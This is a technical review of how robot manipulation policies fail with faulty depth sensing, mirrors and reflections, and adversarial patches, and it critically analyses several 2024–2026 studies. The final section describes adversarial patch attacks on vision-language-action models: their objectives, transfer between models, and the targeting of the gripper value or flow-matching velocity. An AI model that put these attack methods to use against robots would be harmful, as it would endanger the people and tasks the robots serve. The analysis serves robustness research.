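Suppose a camera 60 cm above a table points straight down at a glass jar 5 cm high. The jar's lid is 55 cm from the camera. The gripper's fingers are 4 cm long from palm to tip, and the software sends the fingertips 3 cm below the measured top of the jar. If the depth measurement is correct, the tips stop 2 cm above the table and the palm stops 1 cm above the lid.

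| Measured distance to the lid | Where the fingertips are sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55 cm (correct) | 2 cm above the table | The gripper holds the jar |
| 55.5 cm (0.5 cm too far) | 1.5 cm above the table | The gripper still holds the jar |
| 49.5 cm (10% too near) | 2.5 cm above the lid | The gripper closes on air |
| 60 cm (the table, seen through the glass) | 3 cm below the table's surface | The palm hits the lid |

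The gripper misses completely if the depth is 3 cm or more too near, and the palm hits the lid if it is more than 1 cm too far. Longer fingers would leave more clearance, and a taller jar would leave more room above the table. The sideways error is smaller. For a jar 150 pixels from the image centre and a focal length of 600 pixels, the 10% error moves the grasp sideways by about 1.4 cm, which a wide gripper can tolerate.

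Jiang and colleagues count a depth estimate as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so any estimate between 44 and 69 cm would be correct for this lid. A monocular network can therefore score well on a depth benchmark and still be too inaccurate for choosing how far to lower a gripper.

*Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) compared raw sensor depth with depth repaired by a network in real grasping trials, using a robot hand and 20 attempts per object. The hand grasped a transparent cup 12 times with raw depth and 16 times with repaired depth. It could not grasp a transparent storage box with raw depth, but succeeded in 50% of attempts with repaired depth.

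### Why sensor depth fails ACT policies

Sensor depth can fail to help a policy even when every distance the sensor reports is accurate. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) studies this with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a widely used imitation-learning policy. It aims to separate the effects of noise (small errors in the reported distances) from those of holes (pixels where the sensor reports no distance).

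They started with a real robot arm that had a small stereo depth camera on its wrist and another depth camera on a fixed mount. From 706 recorded episodes, they measured how far the depth points on a flat patch of table strayed from a plane. For the wrist camera, the typical error followed this curve:

noise in mm = 0.35 × (distance ÷ 20 cm)^1.79

The exponent is close to 2, as expected for stereo, where a fixed disparity error causes a depth error that grows with the square of the distance. At the simulated robot's usual working distance, the wrist camera was about 15 times more precise by the usual measure, with 0.19 mm of noise compared with 2.86 mm for the fixed camera. However, 16.4% of the wrist camera's pixels were holes, with no depth reading, compared with 2.1% of the fixed camera's.

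The team then trained policies in simulation, where they could add noise and holes independently. The policies received colour images, depth maps and a validity mask, an extra image marking each depth pixel as measured or missing. The tasks were picking up a cube and stacking one cube on another. For picking, the team tried three image encoders: ResNet-18 trained from scratch, DINOv2 trained on ordinary images, and MoGe-2 trained further on geometry. They trained each version eight times and tested each resulting policy on 200 episodes.

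They measured three things:

- Benefit is the policy's success rate minus that of an RGB-only policy with the same encoder.
- Reliance is how much success falls when a blank map replaces the depth.
- Scene reliance is how much success falls when depth from a different scene replaces the correct depth.

A blank depth map can disrupt a policy just by being unfamiliar. When their depth maps were blanked, policies trained on complete depth performed 25 to 42 points worse than policies trained without depth. Swapped depth maps look normal, so scene reliance is better evidence that a policy uses the geometry.

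The table gives the results in percentage points. "Complete" depth has the camera's noise but no holes, and "sensor" depth has both.

| | Picking, ResNet-18 | Picking, DINOv2 | Picking, MoGe-2 | Stacking, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, complete depth | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
| Benefit, sensor depth | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |
| Scene reliance, complete depth | 8.1 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 14.5 |
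| Scene reliance, sensor depth | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Holes in the depth data removed most or all of the benefit of depth, and policies trained with them hardly used depth. Holes in the wrist camera's data alone did about as much harm as holes in both cameras' data. Noise mattered much less. Picking policies still gained 5.6 to 11.0 points with noise at 20 times the real level, an error of about 4.5 mm. That is plausible given the jar example, where an error of half a centimetre was harmless.

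In stacking, a constant depth map, which carries no geometric information, raised success by 9.1 points, so about half of the gain there may come from the additional network layers rather than geometry. The comparison between complete and sensor depth avoids this problem because both policies have the same layers. All four differences in that comparison were statistically significant.

The main cause was the validity mask. When the team filled each hole with the nearest measured distance but left those pixels marked as missing, the benefit did not return. When they left the holes empty and marked every pixel as valid, the policies relied on depth more but did not succeed more often, since a sixth of the wrist image appeared to be at zero distance. The benefit returned only when they both filled the holes and marked every pixel as valid. It was then 7.1, 7.4 and 10.6 points for the three encoders,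 close to that of complete depth. Rasool and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to disregard depth when the mask marks part of every frame as missing, though they did not look inside the networks to check.

A policy seems to keep using depth the way it learned to in training. Policies trained on depth with holes did not improve when they later received complete depth. Policies trained on complete depth kept using it when holes appeared, which hurt their performance. At the camera's normal rate of holes, the MoGe-2 version did 27.1 points worse than an RGB-only policy, and the DINOv2 version did 14.2 points worse.

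These results may not carry over to glass. The simulated holes were small squares at random positions, so the nearest measured pixel usually gave nearly the right distance. More realistic hole positions made no significant difference in a separate test, but that test did not concentrate holes on the object. When a whole glass jar is missing from the depth map, the nearest measured pixels may belong to the table, in which case filling the hole assigns the table's distance to the jar's lid. This is the case in the last row of the jar table, but with a mask that marks the false distance as valid.

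The noise in Rasool and colleagues' experiments was also independent at every pixel, so it never created a false surface. Yang and colleagues used a harsher mixture of missing values, errors at edges and plausible but wrong surfaces, and they report that several kinds of 3D policy deteriorated sharply, even after training on similar errors. The two papers are compatible if "noise" means small random errors in Rasool's and both holes and false surfaces in Yang's. Rasool and colleagues also tested only one type of policy, and only in simulation, so their prediction that VLAs would learn to ignore incomplete depth is still untested.

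### Telling a wrong depth map from an ignored one

When a robot with a depth camera reaches for a flat picture, the depth map may contain a false bump, or it may be correctly flat but have no influence on the policy. Better sensing would help only in the first case.

Comparing the depth map with the measured scene shows whether the map is wrong, but not whether the policy uses it. The swapped-depth experiment used to measure scene reliance can show whether it does. If swapping the map hardly changes the success rate over many trials, the policy is ignoring depth. If success falls, the policy uses depth, and the next test is whether the error disappears when the policy gets a corrected map of the original scene.

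A more targeted swap could test illusions. The experimenter could put a photo of a bottle on the belt and give PointVLA the point cloud from a scene with a real bottle in the same place. If the arm then reached for the photo, this would be strong evidence that the true point cloud had been preventing it from reaching. If the experimenter instead put a real bottle on the belt and supplied the point cloud of an empty belt, the arm should stay still if the policy relied on measured shape.

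The swap needs a separate depth input, so it cannot work on an RGB-only policy such as GP3, whose estimate of shape exists only inside the network.

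## Mirrors and reflected objects

A second camera or a depth sensor can reveal that a photograph is flat, but the scene in a mirror appears to have depth. An object's reflection in a plane mirror appears directly opposite the object, as far behind the glass as the object is in front of it. A policy that aims at the reflection therefore misses the object by twice its distance from the glass. If a mug stands 12 cm from the mirror, the error is 24 cm.

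When light from a mug bounces off a mirror, it reaches the camera from the same direction as if it came from a second mug behind the mirror. This holds for every camera position, so parallax also places the reflected mug behind the mirror. Suppose two cameras 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 600 pixels, face the mirror from 60 cm away. The real mug is 48 cm from the cameras and shifts by 125 pixels between the two views. The mirror's frame shifts by 100 pixels, and the reflected mug, which appears to be 72 cm away, shifts by 83. A photo of a mug stuck to the glass would shift by 100, like the frame. Comparing the views can therefore show that the photo is flat, but the reflection shifts just as a solid mug behind a window would.

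Some clues still show that the mug is a reflection. Its printing reads backwards, the mirror's frame interrupts the table, and a second gripper moves whenever the first one does. But a policy has to learn what these clues mean, and demonstrations without mirrors don't teach it to.

A mirrored tabletop shows an object's reflection upside down beneath it. The reflection of a 5 cm cube appears to extend 5 cm below the surface, where the gripper can't go. If the camera is 60 cm above the table and 60 cm to one side of the cube, the line of sight to the lowest edge of the reflection crosses the table about 4.6 cm short of the cube. An arm that follows this line closes its gripper on the camera's side of the cube, far enough away to miss it.

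Two mirrors at right angles produce three images of each object, and the third comes from light that bounces off both mirrors. If a mug is 12 cm from one mirror and 9 cm from the other, its images are 24, 18 and 30 cm from it.

### What a depth sensor returns at a mirror

Light from a time-of-flight sensor 60 cm from the mirror travels 60 cm to the glass and another 12 cm to the mug, then returns the same way. The sensor halves this 144 cm path to get 72 cm, which is where the reflected mug appears to be. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with mirrors as being that the sensor reports the length of the light's path via the mirror, not the true distance to the reflected object.

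Stereo cameras reach the same wrong distance by matching the two reflected views. A structured-light sensor fails in the same way because it can still match its projected pattern after reflection. *Matching-based Depth Camera and Mirrors for 3D Reconstruction* (2019) points out that the mirror reverses the pattern on the way out and reverses it again on the way back, which restores the original orientation.

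Real sensors are less consistent than this. According to *Augment Yourself* (2020), mirrors generally reflect infrared less well than visible light, so an infrared pattern probably comes back weaker from a reflection than from a real scene. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes structured-light readings at mirrors as either missing or unreliable. It therefore uses planes marked by hand as the true position of the glass when it tests twelve depth networks on 123 photographs of real mirrors. Those planes come from *Mirror3D* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which annotated 7,011 mirrors in three indoor datasets and found large errors in both the raw sensor depth and the output of depth networks. Whether the sensor returns no depth or the distance of the reflected object, it misses the glass, the surface the arm will hit.

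Measured geometry may therefore make a reflection more convincing. PointVLA's point cloud apparently contained no bottle when the robot faced a photo of one, but if a real bottle stood in front of a mirror, the point cloud could include both the bottle and its reflection. Nobody seems to have tested a policy that uses point clouds with a reflection.

### MIRA-Bench

Yin and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can handle this kind of depth. Their benchmark, MIRA-Bench, has 14,140 questions about 1,011 images with depth maps. The images come from 525 real scenes, which include flat and convex mirrors, windows, water and screens. Some questions are about whether an object is visible directly, only in a reflection, or both. Others are about where the real object is, whether the camera could reach it, or whether moving in a given direction risks a collision.

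The best of ten models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly. People answered 85.0% correctly from colour images and 90.7% when they also had depth maps, and guessing would give 14.1%. The models did especially badly at working out where a reflected object really is (left or right, above or below, and in front or behind), which a robot has to do in some form to use a mirror. The best model score on this task was 22.3%, compared with 79.3% for people.

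For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Yin and colleagues compared four kinds of input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Input | All questions | Reachability | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 30.3 | 57.2 | 52.6 |
| Colour image and depth map | 29.6 | 61.4 | 36.0 |
| Colour image with the mirror marked | 31.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 |
| Both, with the mirror marked | 30.4 | 56.0 | 38.3 |

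Adding depth cut accuracy on collision questions almost to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The published percentages fit a set of 175 collision questions, which would mean a fall from 92 correct answers to 63. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Yin and colleagues attribute it to the distorted distances. However, marking the mirror lowered the score by 7 points, even though the mark contained nothing false, so some of the loss may come simply from changing the input.

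As a control, four models answered 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, and adding depth changed each model's accuracy by less than one point. But these questions were about spatial relations, not collisions, and depth made little difference to the overall score in mirror scenes either. There was no comparison with collision questions about scenes without mirrors. Depth doesn't always reduce accuracy, since SpatialRGPT, a model designed to use it, gained 1.8 points from depth on a subset of the mirror questions.

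### The RoboDojo-Mirror experiment

MIRA-Bench collects answers in words. The main evidence on what robots do comes from RoboDojo-Mirror, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues at Peking University. It adds mirrors to simulated tasks from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies.

The experiment covers five policies. WALL-OSS is a vision-language-action model, VPP2 is a world action model, and Awomo-0.5 and Rex-M1 Preview are two more pretrained robot policies. The fifth is an agentic policy that uses GPT-6 Astra. All five receive colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, but no depth measurements. None had extra training with mirrors.

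Each policy attempted eight tasks: covering blocks with cups, folding clothes, picking up objects, pressing a button a given number of times or by its number, inserting tubes, rearranging T-shaped blocks, stacking blocks and stacking bowls. There were four versions of each scene:

- no mirror
- one upright mirror near an edge of the table
- two upright mirrors at right angles
- a mirrored tabletop in place of the ordinary one

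The objects and the robot started in the same positions in all four conditions. Each of the four pretrained policies attempted each task from five starting layouts with three random seeds, for 120 episodes per condition. Astra attempted each task once from each layout, for 40 episodes per condition. The table shows success rates in percent, and the last column gives the average drop across the three mirror conditions.

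| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 (38.3 to 55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 (34.2 to 46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 (42.2 to 58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 (48.3 to 65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 (1.7 to 20.0) |

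The intervals reflect variation between layouts, so they don't cover what might happen on other tasks. The effect of mirrors differed a lot between tasks. All four pretrained policies covered the blocks in every attempt without a mirror and failed every attempt with one mirror. One mirror affected bowl stacking much less, lowering VPP2's success rate from 100% to 80% and WALL-OSS's from 93% to 73%. VPP2 folded clothes more reliably with two mirrors than with none.

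### What plain panels did

An upright mirror can also block the arm, and it changes the background whether or not it reflects anything. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the upright-mirror conditions for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 using matte, granite-textured panels of the same size in the same position.

They don't give the success rates with these panels, but these follow from their other counts. With one mirror, WALL-OSS succeeded in 26 of 120 episodes. In 9 matched pairs only the mirror episode failed, and in 4 only the panel episode failed. So WALL-OSS succeeded with the panel in 26 + 9 − 4 = 31 episodes, or 25.8%. The same calculation gives the other rates in the third column.

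| Policy and arrangement | Nothing added | Plain panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5 | 34.2 | 15.0 |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8 | 23.3 | 15.8 |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8 | 39.2 | 6.7 |

Most of the drop in success with a single mirror came from having any panel there. WALL-OSS's success rate fell 42 points with the plain panel and 46 with the mirror, and Awomo-0.5's fell 38 and 45. The remaining differences could be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about a quarter of the time if the mirror and the panel were equally harmful. Physical obstruction probably explains much of the loss. WALL-OSS succeeded in 81 cases with nothing added, and in 36 of these it touched the surface and failed with both the mirror and the panel.

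With two mirrors, the reflections clearly reduced success. WALL-OSS's success rate fell 19 points more with the mirrors than with the plain panels, and Awomo-0.5's fell 33 points more. WALL-OSS failed only the mirror episode in 25 pairs and only the panel episode in 2. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and 3.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that 50–88% of mirror-specific failures happened without the robot touching the surface. A mirror-specific failure is one where the policy succeeded both with nothing added and with the plain panel, but failed with the mirror. For WALL-OSS, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel in 7 of 8 such failures with one mirror and 11 of 22 with two. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 9 of 13 and 20 of 34. These cases show that a mirror can cause a failure without a collision. But the percentage leaves out every case where the plain panel also caused a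 failure, so it isn't the share of the total drop that reflections explain.

The panels also can't show which visual property of the mirrors caused the extra failures. A mirror adds false copies of the task's objects, but it also adds clutter and changes the lighting in the image. A panel showing a photograph of an unrelated, cluttered table would help separate these explanations.

### Grasping on a mirrored tabletop

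The mirrored tabletop had no panel control because it replaced the ordinary surface at the same height and size, leaving the arm as much room as before. In that respect, it is better evidence than the single mirror. However, the tabletop also looked unfamiliar, and measuring how much that mattered would require testing a matte surface in an unfamiliar colour.

Liu and colleagues examined grasping on this surface more closely, using tube insertion, block stacking and an extra task, throwing away a bottle. They counted an empty grasp when the gripper closed and rose by at least 2 cm without ever having a target between its fingers. They also counted unconfirmed lifts, which include all empty grasps and any other lift where the object didn't clearly move with the gripper. The table gives the percentage of episodes without and with the mirrored tabletop. Each policy had 45 episodes per condition,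 except Astra, which had 15.

| Policy | Task success | At least one empty grasp | At least one unconfirmed lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 97.8 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 95.6 | 6.7 → 100.0 |
| WALL-OSS | 60.0 → 28.9 | 24.4 → 40.0 | 26.7 → 51.1 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 80.0 → 26.7 | 8.9 → 17.8 | 17.8 → 44.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 → 33.3 | 13.3 → 26.7 | 60.0 → 73.3 |

VPP2 went from no empty grasps to at least one in 43 of 45 episodes, and the change appeared in all three tasks. It was therefore still carrying out the grasp, but in the wrong place, rather than stalling on an unfamiliar image.

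The other policies did not all fail in the same way. When Awomo-0.5 stacked blocks, its successes fell from 10 of 15 to none, but its empty grasps also fell, from 2 to none. Its gripper usually closed at least once without rising. Astra's empty grasps increased only from 2 episodes to 4.

These counts include the gripper's misses but not their direction. If a policy aimed at reflections beneath the table, its misses should fall mostly on the camera's side of the object, as in the cube example, whereas misses caused only by lower precision should scatter in all directions. The recorded trajectories should be enough to check this.

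### Pushing a block joined to its reflection

When an object touches a mirror, it and its reflection form a single outline. Liu and colleagues placed a T-shaped block against an upright mirror in three poses, so that the block and its reflection looked like a cross, the letter I or the Greek letter Π in the head camera's image. The robot had to push the block away from the mirror. It succeeded if it moved the block at least 10 mm and kept a visible gap between the block and its reflection for half a second.

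| Policy | Cross | Π | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 8/15 |
| WALL-OSS | 0/15 | 6/15 | 12/15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

VPP2 hardly moved the block in the Π pose, although it touched the mirror about 12 times per episode. A follow-up test makes it doubtful that the false outline had confused it. The team ran VPP2 from one starting position per pose, with five seeds. In the cross and Π poses, it failed every time, even when a matte patch covered the join between the block and its reflection. When the simulated arm could pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in 5/5 runs in both poses, with or without the patch.

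VPP2's motions were therefore good enough to separate the block, but the glass was blocking them. VPP2 may have been moving its gripper behind the block without accounting for the mirror, or reaching for the reflection and knocking the real block on the way. The success rates don't show which it was doing. The three poses also leave different parts of the block within reach, so differences in success between them may not come from how the outlines look.

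Astra changed its path after touching the mirror and then moved the block. Contact feedback makes this kind of correction possible, but the test doesn't show whether Astra recognized the reflection.

### When the main camera sees only reflections

A mirror can also help by showing what would otherwise be hidden. In the third diagnostic, an elevated panel hid the blocks and cups from the main camera but left their reflections visible. The wrist cameras could still see some of the real objects. The robot had to cover the blocks with cups, remember their colours and uncover them in a given order.

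Liu and colleagues tested the ordinary instruction, a short hint that the visible objects were reflections, and a longer description that also gave the real objects' hidden locations. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 each failed all 45 attempts and touched a cup in at most 27% of episodes with any instruction. Astra touched a cup every time but completed the task in only 1 of 5 episodes with the ordinary instruction, none with the short hint, and 1 with the longer description.

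This is weak evidence about whether policies can use a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 had already failed this task every time with a single mirror and nothing hidden, so hiding the objects could not lower their success rate. Astra completed the task in only 2 of 5 episodes with no mirror. The tests also did not include a version with the objects hidden and the mirror removed, which would have shown whether the reflections helped or hurt. The hints were slightly misleading for the wrist cameras, which could show real objects.

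### Results on a real robot

The team also tested π0.5 (the VLA used in *OVOGO*) and FastWAM (a world action model) on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera and one wrist camera. Each cell in the table is the success rate in percent over 10 trials.

| Task | π0.5: none | π0.5: upright | π0.5: tabletop | FastWAM: none | FastWAM: upright | FastWAM: tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting produce in a basket | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
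| Stacking blocks | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning over a bracket | 90 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Inserting a cylinder | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All tasks | 77.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The results point in the same overall direction as the simulation, so the effect is unlikely to come only from how the simulator draws mirrors. The mirrored tabletop harmed both policies' performance more than the upright mirror did. Putting produce in a basket was affected least, perhaps because it requires less exact placement than stacking blocks.

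These trials did not include plain panels. In simulation, a plain panel did nearly as much harm as a single upright mirror, so the real upright-mirror results may also be mostly due to the panel rather than the reflection. The tabletop results avoid that problem, but if the team laid a mirror on top of the table, the objects stood slightly higher and on a more slippery surface, and both could affect stacking and insertion.

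### How strong the evidence for phantom targeting is

Liu and colleagues describe some failures as consistent with phantom targeting, where the robot acts toward a reflected object. This careful wording is justified because an observer can only infer phantom targeting from where the arm goes, and a push against the glass can have other causes.

The main quantitative evidence is how long the robot touched the surface. With two mirrors, the team selected cases where the policy touched both the mirror and the plain panel but failed only with the mirror. WALL-OSS spent 44% of the episode touching the mirror, compared with 24% for the panel, and Awomo-0.5 spent 32% and 5%. The longer contact with the mirror is consistent with the arm continuing to reach for something behind the glass.

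But there were only 6 such cases for one policy and 7 for the other. The selection also favours this result, because every panel episode in the comparison was a success, and a robot that finishes its task has probably spent less time stuck against a wall. Comparing failures with failures would be fairer.

The number of separate contacts is also ambiguous. Across all tasks, the grippers of these two policies touched mirrors 1,246 times and plain panels 1,156 times. They touched mirrors more often than panels when stacking blocks (454 compared with 264), but much less often when inserting tubes (57 compared with 225) or folding clothes (26 compared with 166). A long push counts as one contact, so these totals don't contradict the finding about duration, but they suggest that reaching for the glass was not a general response to mirrors.

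Spatial mislocalization is an even looser category, because an imprecise policy also misses real targets. The evidence for it is an increase in misses when the mirror is present, as happened with VPP2 on the tabletop.

A more direct test could reuse the technique from the pushing experiment. Researchers would place a mug 12 cm in front of a mirror, let the simulated arm pass through the glass, and record where the gripper closes. If it repeatedly closed about 12 cm behind the mirror and followed the reflection when the mirror moved, it would almost certainly be aiming at the reflection.

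### Why the results do not rank the policies

Astra's average drop was far smaller than the others', and its interval does not overlap with theirs. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, since each policy worked under its own settings and budget. Astra could make up to 100 decisions per episode and received feedback after each movement, along with written instructions describing the task and its scoring. VPP2 carried out 24 actions between observations of the scene, and Awomo-0.5 carried out 8. Any of these differences could affect how well a policy recovers from a mistake, so Astra's smaller drop may not mean that a general-purpose model understands mirrors better.

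Astra's sample was also small, at 40 episodes per condition. It succeeded in 26 episodes without a mirror, 25 with one mirror, 21 with two and 19 on the mirrored tabletop, so its apparent resistance to a single mirror is based on a difference of one episode. On two of the eight tasks, it succeeded at most once in five attempts without a mirror, which left little room for its success rate to fall. It also touched the mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of episodes with one mirror and 85% with two, so avoiding the mirrors does not explain its apparent resistance.

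Newer models may do better, but no mirror results seem to exist for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that compares robot policies across benchmarks, credits these two models with a rapid rise in ordinary robot-control scores. On five benchmarks, the leading policy could reliably complete 43% of tasks (in at least four attempts out of five), up from 25% three months earlier. Ordinary scores are a poor guide to performance with mirrors, because VPP2 had the highest success rate of the five policies when no mirrors were present but lost 45 points on the mirrored tabletop.

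## Adversarial patterns and printed words

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimized to change a network's output. Unlike a photograph or a reflection, it can look like coloured static and still make a grasp fail. Some vision systems also label a sticker that reads "cup" as a cup, although the sticker looks nothing like one and takes no optimization to make.

### The attacker's objective

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the goal of a patch attack as a maximization. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the patch that makes this quantity as large as possible:

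average, over images and placements, of error(policy(image with the patch placed in it))

- The patch is a small block of pixels whose colours the attacker chooses, up to a size limit. Without the limit, the attacker could simply cover the lens.
- The images are camera frames from tasks the robot might perform. Averaging over them gives one patch that works on many tasks.
- The placements are random changes in how the patch appears, such as a new position, rotation or skew. Averaging over them favours patterns that still work from other viewpoints. For a printed patch, they should include changes in lighting too.
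- The error measures how far the policy's action moves from the correct one, or how much worse the robot does at the task.

This objective puts no condition on what the patch looks like to a person, but some patches resemble recognizable objects anyway. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) noticed that several of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. They suspect that a policy trained on a few robots and camera positions reacts strongly to the arm's appearance. If so, these patches work partly as illusions, by adding a fake robot part to the scene.

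An attacker can also interfere with the camera directly, for example by shining a laser into the lens, but this is closer to image corruption than to an illusion.

### Results in simulation

The most important difference between attacks is what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker optimizes the patch on a different network and hopes that it also works on the target.

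Wang and colleagues' 2024 attack on OpenVLA and Tae and Lee's attack on π0 and π0.5 in *DRIFT* (2026) are white-box, while Lu and colleagues' attack is black-box. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), by a different Wang and Han and their colleagues, falls between the two. Its attacker can use the model's internal signals but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of an attempt.

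All four papers used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives average success rates in percent. Tae and Lee report the share of previously solvable tasks that their patch caused to fail, so their results have been converted into success rates.

| Study | Policy | Attacker's access | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | OpenVLA | white-box | 76.5 | 0.0 |
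| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft-w | black-box, via OpenVLA | 98.3 | 5.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft | black-box, via OpenVLA | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | π0 | black-box, via OpenVLA | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Tae and Lee | π0 | white-box | 95.0 | 0.2 |
| Tae and Lee | π0.5 | white-box | 97.3 | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | OpenVLA | partial, first 30 frames | not given | 19.0 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Hume | partial, first 30 frames | not given | 15.8 |

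An attacker who has the policy's weights can make the policy fail almost every time. A patch made using OpenVLA also works well against the two OpenVLA-oft models, which are improved versions of OpenVLA, but it barely affects π0, which has a different design and training data.

Even the 6-point drop on π0 may have little to do with how the patch was optimized. Lu and colleagues don't report a result for a random patch on π0, but random patches have caused failures in other experiments. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points, and Tae and Lee found that a small random patch made π0 fail 3.7% of the tasks it could otherwise do. Patches transfer weakly even between π0 and its successor, π0.5. A patch that Tae and Lee optimized on π0 made π0.5 fail 8.9% of its tasks, compared with 6.5% for a random patch of the same size.

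An attacker seems to need the weights of the target policy or a closely related one. This is not much of an obstacle for robots that run OpenVLA or π0, since anyone can download the weights of both models.

The 2026 figures for OpenVLA are hard to compare with the rest. The paper counts every failed episode as a success for the attack, which should include failures the patch didn't cause. But it reports a success rate of only 12.0% for one older attack on the longest tasks, and OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the time on those tasks with no patch in the 2024 study. The paper may therefore be leaving out episodes that would have failed anyway.

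### Attacking the action

OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each number from 256 levels, and neighbouring levels differ by about 0.007. A patch that makes the network choose a wrong level may therefore hardly change the motion.

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this basic attack with three that account for the size or direction of the movement. The table gives average failure rates in percent for patches aimed at the three position values. The team made one set of patches from simulated images and another from real robot images, and tested both in the simulator.

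| Aim of the patch | Made from simulated images | Made from real images |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Any wrong level | 99.5 | 78.8 |
| As far as possible from the correct action | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Away from the correct direction of travel | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| A chosen action (no change in position) | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The attacker's aim mattered most for patches made from real images, which had to work on models and scenes unlike those the team had optimized them on. Of these patches, only those designed to push the action as far as possible from the correct one still caused failure every time. Forcing a chosen action gives the attacker more control but is a stricter goal, because only one output satisfies it. Here the chosen action was to stay still, and the arm did move less along the attacked axis.

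For grasping, the gripper value is the most vulnerable. A patch made using real images to hold only this value at zero caused the robot to fail 98.8% of the tasks in the set built around picking up different objects. Patches that targeted a single position or rotation value caused failures in 22.2% to 69.2% of these tasks. An arm can correct a small detour after the next image, but it can't lift anything if the gripper never gets the right command.

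### Attacking internal features

An attacker without the target's weights has to avoid exploiting quirks of the network used to make the patch. Lu and colleagues therefore aimed at the vision encoder's image features. They argue that the features of related policies are roughly linear functions of each other, which gives a lower limit:

change in target's features ≥ a × change in surrogate's features − b

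The surrogate is the network the attacker has. The constant a describes how well the linear relation preserves changes in the direction where it preserves them least, and b describes how far the true relation departs from linear. If a is close to zero, the formula guarantees nothing. In the reported measurements, a linear fit explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The formula also covers only features, and a policy may still pick up the cup when its features change.

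The full method also aims to draw attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and to make the patch's features resemble words such as "pick up" and "left". These two aims contributed little. Against OpenVLA-oft, a patch made from real images reduced the success rate to 61.5%. Dropping the attention aim changed this to 62.5% and dropping the word aim to 63.5%, but dropping the attack on features raised it to 85.8%.

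Tae and Lee attacked a different internal quantity, which exists only in flow-matching policies. Like Diffusion Policy, these policies refine random noise into actions. π0, one of them, takes ten steps:

next estimate = current estimate + velocity ÷ 10

The network calculates the velocity from the current estimate, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. Earlier research had found π0 fairly resistant to patches. Tae and Lee argue that those patches were designed to change either the final action or the image features, without accounting for the velocity calculation. Their own patch maximizes the change in velocity at the first step, and the remaining nine steps carry the error forward.

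Targeting more steps made the patch weaker. It caused failures in 99.8% of solvable tasks when it targeted one step, but in 77.5% when it targeted three. The paper's explanation is that the pixel changes that most disturb an early step partly counteract those that disturb later ones.

In five episodes with the patch that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, compared with around step 46 without the patch. The arm then moved about 40 cm on average with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Tae and Lee call this a phantom grasp, but it isn't phantom targeting because the arm didn't aim at anything, unlike a robot reaching for a photograph.

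The partially observable attack aims to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm towards sharp turns. With both aims, 81% of OpenVLA's episodes failed, compared with 64% without the attention aim and 67% without the motion aim. The attacker needed only 30 early frames, probably because a fixed camera's view of a table changes little during a task. With 10 frames, the attack was much weaker on some tasks.

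### From a digital patch to a printed one

In most of these experiments, software pastes the patch into the image with its exact colours. A printed patch's appearance in a camera image depends on the printer, the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera's exposure, and it may also be altered by blur or reflections.

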